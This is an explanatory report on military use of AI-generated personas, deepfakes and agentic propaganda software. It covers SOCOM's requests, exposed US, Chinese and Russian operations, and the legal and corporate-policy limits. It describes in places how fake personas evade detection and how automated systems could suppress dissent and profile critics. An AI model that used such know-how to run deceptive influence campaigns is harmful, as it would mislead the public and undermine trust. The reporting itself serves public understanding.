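# Should militaries use AI-generated personas and deepfakes for online influence operations?

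## What the US military has asked for and what it has already done

An influence operation is an organised effort, open or secret, to change what a chosen audience believes or does. Militaries have long run them with leaflets, radio broadcasts and planted rumours, and since the late 2000s the US military has run many through news-style websites and social media. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which runs the country's special forces and coordinates the military's online messaging to foreign audiences, has now asked industry for AI software that can invent people, forge video and conduct propaganda campaigns with little human help. Defence advocates say the United States needs such tools to compete with Russia and China. Disinformation researchers and ethicists say the tools damage the credibility and public trust that democracies depend on.

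The Pentagon calls its messaging to foreign audiences military information support operations (MISO), a term that replaced "psychological operations". MISO can be truthful and openly attributed to its source. The debate is about using fake speakers or recordings.

An AI-generated persona is an online identity with an invented face, voice or biography, which its operator passes off as a real person. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video made to pass as genuine. Journalists often use "deepfake" for invented faces too, but the word fits best when the fake shows a real person or event. The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023) cites a shoddy video from the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to order his troops to surrender. The person shown in such a forgery can publicly deny it, but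 nobody can disown the words of an invented persona because there is no real person behind the identity. The persona misleads the audience about who is speaking and how many people really hold the view.

The military can separately choose whether to disclose its sponsorship of a message prominently, disclose it where few readers will look, or leave it out. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* explains that practitioners call a message "overt" if its sponsor is identified anywhere. They call it "covert" if the sponsor is hidden. Roy Revie, who studied the Pentagon's news sites as a doctoral student at the University of Bath, objected in 2015 that a notice on an "About" page lets the department claim full transparency while "putting the onus onto the user" to find out who is talking. Much of what the US military has done online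 has disclosed its sponsorship only where few readers will look.

### Three requests to industry

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) periodically publishes a list of technologies it would like companies to build. Its science and technology directorate issued one in 2020, mostly about lasers, robots and other hardware, and in October 2022 quietly added a section on military information support operations. SOCOM wanted better means for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns", including "next generation" deepfake video to carry messages through "non-traditional channels". It also wanted to take over internet-connected household devices to learn what messages a local population would accept. The wording is unusually blunt, since governments normally use "disinformation" for what their adversaries do. The Intercept reported the addition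 in March 2023, and SOCOM did not respond to its request for comment.

The 2024 request, described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024), was for online personas of people who do not exist. It appeared in a 76-page list from Joint Special Operations Command, the part of SOCOM responsible for its most secretive missions. Each persona should look like a unique human being, with several facial expressions and photographs good enough for a government identity document. The command also wanted video and audio, including "selfie video" with a matching artificial background, all "undetectable by social media algorithms". The list mentions software similar to StyleGAN, which the chip company Nvidia released in 2019. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces faces and another is trained to distinguish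 them from photographs. Each improves against the other until the faces look real.

Many government services now ask applicants to film themselves to prove that a live person matches an identity photo, and The Intercept suggested that SOCOM may want selfie video to defeat such checks. The only purpose stated in the entry, though, is to "gather information from public online forums". If that is the only use, it is intelligence collection rather than an influence operation. But a persona convincing enough to join a closed discussion could also be used to influence it.

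By 2025 the US military's aim had moved from making fake material to automating the campaign. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* describes a list in which SOCOM asks for agentic systems, AI software that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human instruction. Several such programs, built on large language models (the text generators behind products like ChatGPT), would take specialised roles and work as a team. SOCOM's reason was that online discussion moves too fast for military personnel to engage with it, while a program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

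The software would collect and analyse what people are posting, then reply with messages that serve MISO objectives. It would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material for friendly messages to cite. This seems to mean that one part of the system would write the evidence that another part cites. It is less clear what SOCOM meant by "suppress", but the surrounding text is about replying to posts, so it probably meant rebutting opponents or drowning them out rather than getting their posts deleted.

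Another passage calls for the program to "access profiles, networks, and systems" belonging to people who try to discredit the military's messages, and to use what it learns to write something more persuasive for that particular person or group. The wording covers both reading a critic's public profile and breaking into the critic's accounts. It also isn't limited to enemy soldiers or officials, and would include a local journalist who exposed a fake account.

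SOCOM also wanted software agents that would imitate the knowledge, personality and culture of particular individuals and groups, so that planners could test campaigns on them before release. It hoped to scale this up to "comprehensive models of entire societies". It also kept the deepfake request from the earlier list.

This time SOCOM replied. Its spokesman, Dan Lessard, acknowledged that the command was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". He said that it develops and uses all of them under the Defense Department's Responsible AI framework, which requires human oversight and decision-making, and that its internet-based MISO follows US law and policy and does not target the American public. In his published statement, he did not address the phrase about dissenting arguments or whether the messages would name their sponsor. Human oversight is also hard to reconcile with the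 drafters' argument that people are too slow to take part in the conversation. Requiring a person to approve every reply would bring back the delay, while having one approve only the general plan would leave individual messages without human review.

SOCOM's wish lists are good evidence of what the command wants and how its planners think about their audiences, but they do not prove that it bought or deployed anything. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes the document behind the 2023 story as a public call for commercial bids to fill future capability gaps, and SOCOM hoped to buy the items on the 2025 list within five to seven years. None of The Intercept's three articles identifies a resulting contract, a finished product, or an operation that used one. Evidence of what the military has done comes from several operations that outsiders have caught or officials have acknowledged.

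### From persona software to the 2022 takedown

The US military wanted fake online personas before AI made them convincing. In a 2011 interview quoted on the blog Emptywheel, Commander Bill Speaks, a spokesman for US Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the Middle East, acknowledged that the Air Force had a contract for "Persona Management Software", a tool for running false online identities. Press reports linked it to a CENTCOM programme called Operation Earnest Voice. General James Mattis, then CENTCOM's commander, had told a Senate committee that the programme aimed to disrupt the recruitment and training of suicide bombers, deny adversaries safe havens and counter extremist ideology. According to The Black Vault, which publishes government records, the military never disclosed how it measured success.

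According to Propaganda Critic's *Operation Earnest Voice*, Speaks said the personas would talk to people in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto, never to Americans, and would stay off Facebook and Twitter because those companies' terms of service forbid fake accounts. The restriction on platforms matters most, given what Facebook and Twitter later found.

SOCOM meanwhile ran a more open programme, the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. In 2008 it sought contractors to build foreign-language news sites, for which local freelancers would write articles that military commands could use in the "Global War on Terror". General Dynamics Information Technology won the contract, and ten sites followed. The sites disclosed their military sponsorship but looked like independent news outlets.

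A House amendment to cut $19.7 million from the programme failed by 238 votes to 185, The Durango Herald reported, even though the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that the sites were poorly coordinated with the State Department and the Pentagon's other propaganda programmes. The defence law for fiscal 2014 then limited spending on the initiative to $2 million, for winding it up and moving some of its capabilities elsewhere in the military, according to Eurasianet. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) traces how the sites came back under new names after the ban, with Al-Shorfa becoming Al-Mashareq and Central Asia Online splitting into three regional outlets. They still named CENTCOM as their sponsor, but usually on an "About" page rather than in the social media posts through which most readers found the articles.

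In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave the data to outside researchers. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) called the activity the most extensive covert pro-Western influence operation that open-source researchers had yet analysed. Twitter's data covered 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts, plus 24 accounts added the day before publication. Meta's covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Some of the Twitter accounts belonged to the openly sponsored web initiative, but the covert campaigns ran over almost five years and targeted Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East.

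The operators were already using AI-generated personas. They gave fake people GAN-made faces and had them pose as locals, run sham news outlets and post links in other people's discussion groups. Most of the posts praised the United States and attacked Russia, China or Iran. Some spread wild rumours, such as one that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing.

Few people engaged with the posts. The average tweet drew 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers, though two videos from the sham Central Asian outlets reached hundreds of thousands of views. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the US military. Likes and retweets don't measure belief, so the posts could still have swayed readers who didn't react, but the figures give little support to the idea that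 a false local identity attracts people who would ignore an openly labeled account.

The operators were also careless. Accounts in the Afghan and Central Asian groups tended to post at 15- or 30-minute intervals, often in the first second of a minute. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) says the network posted mainly during US business hours. Agentic software could easily vary its timing, so posting times may not give away future operations.

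The public evidence does not quite establish that CENTCOM ran the covert accounts, though later press accounts often state this as fact. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory did not name an organisation. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as "presumptive countries of origin". In November 2022 Meta went further and reported links to "individuals associated with the US military". The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, tied at least some of the activity to the Pentagon and said CENTCOM was facing scrutiny.

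After the White House, the State Department and some Pentagon officials objected to the tactics, Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defense for policy, ordered every command that conducts online psychological operations to give a full account of its activities within weeks, according to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*. The Pentagon's spokesman, Pat Ryder, confirmed the review but neither confirmed nor denied that the fake accounts were the military's. In an AFP story carried by Malay Mail (2022), he defended military information support operations (MISO) as lawful and "as old as warfare itself", and said that against adversaries the military may sometimes want to use information that is "not truthful". In 2024, Reuters exposed a US military campaign against China's Covid vaccine that also used fake accounts.

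### The news sites of 2026

Any changes the review led to may be visible in a set of websites. In April 2026 The Intercept identified two of them, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who had worked on *Unheard Voice*, followed their shared code and in May reported a network of seven.

| Site | Languages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Fassel | Arabic, English | Iran, the Houthis, Hamas, Gaza |
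| Pishtaz News | Farsi, English | Iran's military, economy and internal repression |
| Entorno Diario (now offline) | Spanish, English, Portuguese | China's role in Latin America |
| Kontur Novosti | Russian | Criticism of the Kremlin, support for Ukraine |
| GlobalWatch | Several, including Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean | Security and defence |
| BlueShift News | English | Space |
| Focus News | Several Indo-Pacific languages | Regional security, economics and China |

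The "About" pages of Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News attribute the sites to an unnamed "international media organization" with US government funding and do not mention the military. The evidence for a link to the Pentagon is that four of the seven sites share a web-tracking tag with Al-Mashareq, which had named CENTCOM as its sponsor, and that General Dynamics Information Technology, the original web initiative contractor, was buying Google advertisements for all seven. DiResta cautions that this does not prove who commissions or edits the articles. Neither CENTCOM nor the Defense Department answered The Intercept's questions about the two sites it found.

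Distribution had changed most. The sites' main accounts on X gathered more than 67 million views, and DiResta found no swarm of fake accounts promoting them. She infers that the operators bought the audience. X has no full public archive of advertisements, so her inference rests on the pattern of views. Entorno Diario's Spanish account got more than 56 million views from 227 posts, or roughly 250,000 each, while its English account published similar material and averaged 18 views per post. Accounts with tiny followings would get hundreds of thousands or millions of views on some posts, then almost none on later ones. Advertising explains this well, and advertisements for five of the sites appeared on Meta's platforms, some flagged for lacking a required disclaimer. A view on X means only that a post appeared on a screen, and more than four-fifths of the total came from Entorno Diario, which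 no longer exists.

The articles DiResta checked were mostly accurate. She recovered 553 pages from Entorno Diario, and about 70% of them mentioned China, none favourably. She then examined 42 articles promoted on X, with help from two language models, and found only one major factual error, which confused a Colombian gang with a Mexican one. The slant came from which facts the articles included and how they arranged them. One article took a real murder of a woman in Bogotá and linked it to a Chinese company's real delay in delivering a hospital, because she had to travel further for treatment. Other sites in the network may have been less accurate. The Intercept found that Al-Fassel had described the Houthis as "crippled" one day before they fired cruise missiles at Israel.

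The network also continued to use invented people. DiResta could not verify 31 of the 55 bylines she collected across it, and one of the names belongs to a journalist in a Hollywood film. Some of the bylines may be pseudonyms that protect local writers. Al-Fassel also published a video with an Arabic-speaking newsreader whom two specialists judged to be AI-generated, partly because he almost never blinked.

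Some suspicious readers asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether particular claims were true, and one wanted to know who was paying to promote a post. In the replies that DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed the claims one by one and never identified the outlets as US-funded. She found only one user who did, while another suspected Israel. This is fairly direct evidence that a notice on an "About" page does little to inform readers, since the notice existed and almost nobody in the conversation knew what it said.

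The clearest case of AI-written material is La Tilde, a site for Latin American readers launched in early 2026. It mixes personal finance tips with praise for US military operations, including a glowing account of the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and it carries the same vague funding notice. *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (Biddle, 2026) cites an unnamed defence official who said that the site serves Special Operations Command South, the special forces headquarters for the region. The headquarters' spokesman replied with the text of the "About" page and declined to say more, neither confirming nor denying the official's account. US Southern Command, the broader regional command, denied funding, operating or having any official association with La Tilde, but its denial covered only itself.

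Biddle ran articles from the site through Pangram, a service that estimates whether a language model produced a text, and got multiple hits. The hits would be weak evidence alone, because such detectors sometimes flag human prose and can easily misjudge stiff promotional copy. The images are stronger evidence of AI use. Image file names included part of the prompt used to generate them, a diploma had garbled lettering, and the White House portico was missing several columns. The articles that promoted Southern Command used real photographs from the Pentagon's media library.

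## What US law, the law of war and AI companies' rules allow

The CIA would normally need the president's written approval before running a network of invented Kyrgyz bloggers, but a military command usually would not. The difference comes from an exception in the law on covert action, which Congress clarified in the military's favour in 2018 and 2019.

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. No agency may spend money on a covert action unless the president has issued a "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The congressional intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the action starts, but in extraordinary circumstances the president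 can limit access to eight congressional leaders.

A campaign of fake personas fits this definition closely. But the definition excludes "traditional" military activities, a term Congress did not define there. In 2018 Congress made clear that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity, under section 394(c) of Title 10 (*Authorities concerning military cyber operations*). Section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, now printed in a note to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, extended this treatment to clandestine operations in the "information environment", whether or not they involve hacking. Congress listed "influence" among the permitted purposes and included areas where no hostilities are taking place.

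The word "clandestine" is misleading here. Military lawyers ordinarily call an operation "clandestine" if nobody is supposed to notice it, and "covert" if its sponsor is supposed to stay deniable. A fake blogger has to be noticed to influence anyone, so "covert" fits better. Chesney (2019), in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, pointed out that Congress had defined "clandestine" broadly enough to include deniable operations, so section 1631 covers what most people would call covert action. He thought that without section 1631, the military would have struggled to show that influence campaigns unrelated to any expected fighting were traditional military activities.

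The exemption applies only if the president or the defence secretary authorises the operation and it serves one of several listed military purposes. Section 1631 does not itself authorise any particular operation, so a command must still get that approval. But the purposes are so broad that nearly all persona campaigns would meet one of them.

### What Congress gets to hear

When an operation falls outside the covert action rules, the military reports it to different committees, mostly after the fact. The defence secretary must brief the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers every quarter on significant information operations, including every clandestine one. In 2019, Chesney complained that Congress had set no 48-hour deadline for reporting the most sensitive information operations, as it had for cyber operations.

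Congress partly answered this in December 2022, a few months after Twitter and Meta removed the pro-American accounts. Under section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the defence committees must receive written notice within 48 hours after a regional or functional command begins a new MISO plan or changes the scope of an existing one. The notice must describe the audience, tactics, personnel and cost, and the committees also receive an annual report. The statute still uses the term MISO, although the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the older term inside the Pentagon.

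This is real oversight, but only of the plan. An agentic system could invent a thousand personas and rewrite their arguments every hour without changing the plan's stated audience or tactics, and Congress would have no automatic right to a new notice. Contractors are another weak point, since companies have built and promoted much of this material. A provision in the fiscal 2026 defence bill requires the Pentagon to keep a database of every commercial vendor involved in clandestine military operations, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025).

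None of these provisions requires messages to be true or speakers to be real. Congress did tell the Pentagon's principal information operations adviser to set standards for attributing operations, but added the qualifier "if any", so a command can comply without naming itself. Lawmakers knew what the technology could do, since in the same 2019 act they ordered a study of foreign "machine-manipulated media", which they defined to include recordings that "depict individuals who do not exist".

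### Propaganda aimed at Americans

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 governs the State Department's information programmes and the government's foreign broadcasters. It does not cover the Pentagon, although many people believe that it used to stop the Pentagon from propagandising Americans and that Congress removed this protection in 2012. The amendment lifted a ban on circulating material made under those programmes inside the United States. Since July 2013 the State Department and the broadcasters have been able to make it available at home, but they still may not spend money to influence American public opinion. As amended, the provision in Title 22 of the U.S. Code applies to those two bodies and "to no other department or agency". *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization*, published by USAGM, the agency that now oversees the broadcasters, confirms that neither the original act nor its amendments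 apply to the Defense Department.

Other laws do bind the Pentagon:

- **A permanent spending ban.** Since 2009 the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes* has barred the department from paying for publicity or propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically authorises it.
- **A government-wide ban.** Congress has put a similar rule in its spending laws since 1951. The current version also covers contractors, according to Protect Democracy's *Propaganda Rider Two Pager* (2026), and officials who break it can lose their jobs or face criminal penalties.
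- **A ban on clandestine MISO.** Section 398(c) forbids the Pentagon to fund a clandestine operation "designed to influence" US politics, policies or media, or the opinions of "United States persons".

The last ban closes a gap the exemption created. Covert actions may not aim to influence American politics or opinion, but that prohibition stopped applying to clandestine military messaging when Congress classed it as something other than covert action. Section 398(c) restores the prohibition in nearly the same words.

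The word "designed" leaves a gap, however, for material that reaches Americans incidentally. A Farsi post that an American happens to read is lawful, and an English article meant for readers in Manila probably is too. Keeping to a foreign audience is manageable for a website but much harder for software that replies to strangers in real time, because an account arguing in Arabic may belong to a US citizen in Michigan. The Pentagon's information operations adviser must run a "rigorous risk management process" for this kind of exposure, but the statute sets no limit on how much exposure is acceptable.

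### Lies that armies may tell each other

The law of armed conflict permits much deception but prohibits perfidy. Under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, a combatant may not kill, injure or capture an adversary by leading him to believe that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect the combatant, and then betraying that belief. Camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation are lawful ruses. The United States has not ratified the protocol and disagrees that perfidy includes capture.

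A forged video of a commander ordering a retreat could make troops abandon a strong position. Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crockett, writing in the Lieber Institute's *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), treat such an order as a ruse. Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, argues that it could be perfidy if it sends the troops somewhere they are then killed or captured. Jensen and Crockett's reading is better, because soldiers who obey a forged order are trusting their chain of command, and nothing in the order makes them think that the law of war protects them. Akkuş applies the same logic to a hypothetical case in which false broadcasts lure 500 soldiers into an ambush in an apparently undefended village, and concludes that the defenders could probably justify the broadcasts as a ruse.

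The law treats a fake surrender differently. In Jensen and Crockett's scenario, a commander under heavy attack receives a fake video in which his own chief of defence staff announces that the enemy has surrendered and tells him to stand down. The enemy troops then walk into the city and open fire. This is perfidy because the defenders held back out of a duty to spare people who surrender. The video again shows the victims' own superior, so the legal difference depends on the belief it exploits rather than whose face it shows. If the attackers had taken everyone prisoner unharmed, states bound by the protocol would still call it perfidy, but the United States would not.

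Invented civilians who post to other civilians are the hardest case, and the closest to what the US military has done. Article 37 lists pretending to be a civilian as an example of perfidy, but prohibits it only when the pretence is the means of killing, injuring or capturing an adversary. The ban would therefore cover a persona that arranged a meeting with an enemy officer so that soldiers could shoot him, but not a fake local blogger who complains about Chinese construction firms.

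Two other articles of the protocol protect civilians more directly. Article 51(2) prohibits acts or threats of violence meant mainly to spread terror among them, and Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare them during military operations. Jensen and Crockett think these articles together "greatly limit" deepfakes. A fake warning of a nuclear attack could violate Article 51(2). The fake surrender in their example might also violate Article 57(1), because civilians who heard the news left their shelters just before the shooting began.

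In the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, Hitoshi Nasu interprets the duty of care as less demanding. Nasu argues that commanders must consider the likely harm to civilians and take feasible steps to reduce it, but that spreading a deepfake is unlikely to count as an "attack" subject to the strict rules on targeting. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding expert study of the law on cyber operations, supports a similar reading. Wofford (2025) explains in *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* that the manual's commentary would allow lies on social media, even lies aimed at civilians, provided that they are neither an attack nor a threat of one.

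The narrower reading seems right for political persuasion, which puts nobody in immediate danger, but it is much harder to accept for practical information. Wofford cites Russian falsehoods about evacuation routes and medical supplies in Ukraine. Such falsehoods can get people killed even if a deepfake spreading them would not qualify as an attack. He proposes banning operations that threaten civilians' survival when the danger is excessive compared with the expected military benefit. That would be a new rule, though a commander who spread false evacuation routes would already struggle to show constant care.

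### Where there is no war

The law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations only during an armed conflict, as Akkuş notes, citing the Tallinn Manual. Some of the accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022 addressed Central Asians, with whom the United States was not at war. A military command cannot use that law's permission for ruses to justify a false persona in Kazakhstan or Colombia.

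That does not make the persona illegal, because states may generally do what international law does not prohibit. The peacetime rule most likely to forbid it is non-intervention, which bars one state from coercing another over its domestic affairs. Nasu argues that a deepfake meant to force a government to change its policy could break this rule, but that one meant to stir up dissent probably would not. States spread false information abroad so often that the practice counts as non-coercive interference. A 1936 treaty bans false broadcasts that damage international understanding, but only a limited number of states are parties to it.

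Elections may be an exception, because senior British and American officials have given manipulating another country's electoral system and election outcome as an example of prohibited intervention. By that standard, the US government would find it hard to defend personas that told Bolivians the wrong polling date. Personas that only argued for a candidate would be easier to defend, because it is hard to prove that one persona affected the result.

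Sovereignty adds little to the legal limits on online influence operations. States disagree about whether it is a separate rule that a remote operation can break. The Tallinn Manual treats it as one, and looks for physical effects on another state's territory or interference with the functions of its government. Ordinary propaganda causes neither. The targeted country can make the deception a crime under its own law, but, as Nasu observes, such laws hardly deter a state that sponsors the campaign.

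This division between war and peace is central to a 2023 Modern War Institute article by Major John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer teaching at the Naval War College. He sorts deepfakes into five categories by who appears in them and whether that person consented.

| Category | Military use he imagines |
|---|---|
| Living person, no consent | A forged Islamic State leader discourages recruits |
| Living person, consent | A commander appears to be in several places at once |
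| Dead person, no consent | Osama bin Laden criticises al-Qaeda's fighters |
| Dead person, consent | A president killed in war keeps addressing his troops |
| Invented person or event | None; his examples are Russian and Chinese |

The categories help identify particular problems, such as violations of the customary rules against degrading the dead, but a deepfake's category doesn't determine whether it is lawful. For example, an ambush that relied on a forged video of a general surrendering would be perfidy even if the general had consented to the video. AI-generated personas fall into the last category, for which Tramazzo suggests no American use.

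He concludes that the United States should develop deepfakes to deceive enemies and protect its troops in armed conflict, but should not use them in competition short of armed conflict. He opposes peacetime use because he expects the damage to American credibility to outweigh the gain. He does not consider the technology inherently illegal, and he thinks section 394(c) "likely exempts" deepfakes that support military campaigns from the covert action rules.

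### What AI companies permit

The law leaves so much room that an AI company's terms may be stricter than any rule that binds the military. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit deceit, impersonation, foreign election interference, and using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. The policies do not mention influence operations by name, but OpenAI has banned ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, for supporting covert ones.

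National security work requires OpenAI's approval, and the company may exempt chosen government partners from rules that apply to everyone else. Its separate principles for these partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They also rule out OpenAI's support for fabricating evidence, but only in domestic use. OpenAI does not categorically exclude offensive military operations, and the principles do not specifically address propaganda abroad.

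Some older statements from its competitors, made before the Pentagon's contract disputes of 2026, were more direct. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence but would still be bound by its ban on disinformation campaigns. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited impersonating people, or passing off AI output as human work, in order to deceive. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models banned disinformation and military use, but in November 2024 the company opened Llama to US national security agencies.

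Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that in those disputes the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms, blacklisted the company and then reached a deal with OpenAI. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI's three red lines do not include foreign influence operations. The Decoder lists them as domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions.

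The published terms therefore do not clearly apply the ban on deception to the Pentagon. A properly authorised persona campaign against a foreign audience would usually be lawful under US law, which is the contract's standard. OpenAI does keep some practical control, because the models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that it operates. The company says that it does not supply versions with the "guardrails off", and that it can run and update classifiers to detect breaches of its red lines. A model might still refuse to write as a fake persona, but the contract language gives the military a strong argument that it should comply.

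The question became more pressing in August 2026, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's department-wide AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Having these chatbots on the portal is not evidence that anyone uses them for propaganda.

A military command that was refused could use an open-weight model instead, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer then cannot read the prompts, update the safeguards or close the account. The licence may still forbid deception, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the campaign and then sue the US government.

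## The case for: matching Russia and China

The main argument for AI-generated personas and automated propaganda is that America's rivals already use them. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its research for the Pentagon, told The Intercept in 2025 that "regimes like those from China and Russia" run AI-enabled influence efforts at scale, and that groups tied to the Chinese state have designed systems for "public opinion warfare". He said that "countering those campaigns likely requires AI at-scale responses". General Richard Clarke, then the head of SOCOM, said in 2020 that "we're going to have to have artificial intelligence and machine learning tools" for information operations.

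The argument has three premises: rivals run large-scale AI influence campaigns, such campaigns can change opinion, and the United States needs the same kind of tools to respond. Marcellino did not state the second premise, but SOCOM plainly assumed it when it asked for software that could steer online debate in real time.

### Chinese systems with small audiences

The best-known evidence about China comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein, a former Defense Department official, and Brett Benson, a political scientist, both at Vanderbilt University, found 399 pages of its internal documents. The New York Times broke the story in August 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Benson and Goldstein explain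 in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) that the company harvests social media posts, builds profiles of targeted users, and has AI personas use the profiles to engage and manipulate those users. SOCOM asked for much the same thing in 2025, including messages tailored to a particular critic.

The files are good evidence of what GoLaxy built and whom it watched, but weaker evidence that its work succeeded. Defense One (2025) reports that the company held profiles of 117 US lawmakers and appears to have worked with senior figures in Chinese intelligence, the Communist Party and the military, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it. Lawfare notes that the researchers tie GoLaxy to operations around Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election, but claims about how well its personas work come from the company, which has reason to impress its clients.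 According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy told reporters that it had built neither a bot network nor tools for profiling individuals and that it answers to no government agency, but its own documents contradict at least the denial about profiling.

OpenAI has an outside view of other Chinese operations because it can read what its users type and then look for the results online. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan "cyber special operations" with ChatGPT. The targets included Japan's prime minister and Chinese dissidents. One status report the user wanted help with mentioned 300 operators in a single province and similar teams in others, which is a large effort, though people do much of the work.

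In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more cases. In the first, operators posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They also drafted a plan for Facebook that combined lifelike personas, paid advertisements and backup accounts. In the second, operators produced cartoons about US tariffs and batches of short comments. One operator called their accounts a "water army", the Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

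Hardly anyone responded to either campaign. OpenAI rated them 1 and 2 on the Breakout Scale, CyberScoop reports, which runs from 1, for material that stays on one platform and within its original audience, to 6. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI is not neutral, since it wants to build data centres itself, but that would give it a reason to exaggerate the threat rather than play it down. An earlier Chinese operation reached a 4 by placing long articles critical of the United States in Latin American media. OpenAI thinks the operators may have paid for some of the placements.

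### Russia's most successful operation

Russia supplies a stronger case. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes a group of Russian accounts that the company named Dark Clark. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated 5 out of 6.

The group mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It appears to have controlled a research body called the Social Research Center through an invented woman, Mia Clark. The centre's local researchers wrote much of its published material and apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

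The group's most far-reaching hoax began in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the operators posed as a regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school held such an event. The story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering Poland.

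The group also released fake audio during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The measured impact of Dark Clark therefore consists of news stories, fact-checks, official denials and a politician's reaction. These show how far a falsehood travelled, which is what the Breakout Scale measures, but not how many people believed it. An official denial can count as evidence of reach even if everyone believes the denial. The operators' own reports are unreliable because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims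 "cannot be taken at face value".

The operators relied surprisingly little on AI. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes made up a minority of their activity. OpenAI thought the operation closely resembled complex campaigns from before generative AI, with some tasks made easier. The Peruvian hoax depended on a false email address and some knowledge of Polish history. This case is a reason to take Russian deception seriously, but it is weak evidence that AI at scale explains that deception's success.

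Other Russian operators have used AI more directly. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) mentions a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a state media outlet, who used Anthropic's Claude to churn out articles. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) covers a campaign aimed at Africa and Britain that appeared to be run by a marketing company.

| Operation | Apparent operator | Known or suspected state link |
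|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy | Company | Origin in a state institute; reported work with intelligence, party and military figures |
| Data centre comments | Private technology company | Chinese provincial governments as clients |
| Tariff cartoons | Unidentified | Vocabulary typical of China's public security system |
| Dark Clark | Unidentified group in Russia | Possible ties to the Politology network |
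| Stop News | Marketing company | Not established; Russian origin |
| Sputnik Moldova articles | Former editor-in-chief | Russian state media |

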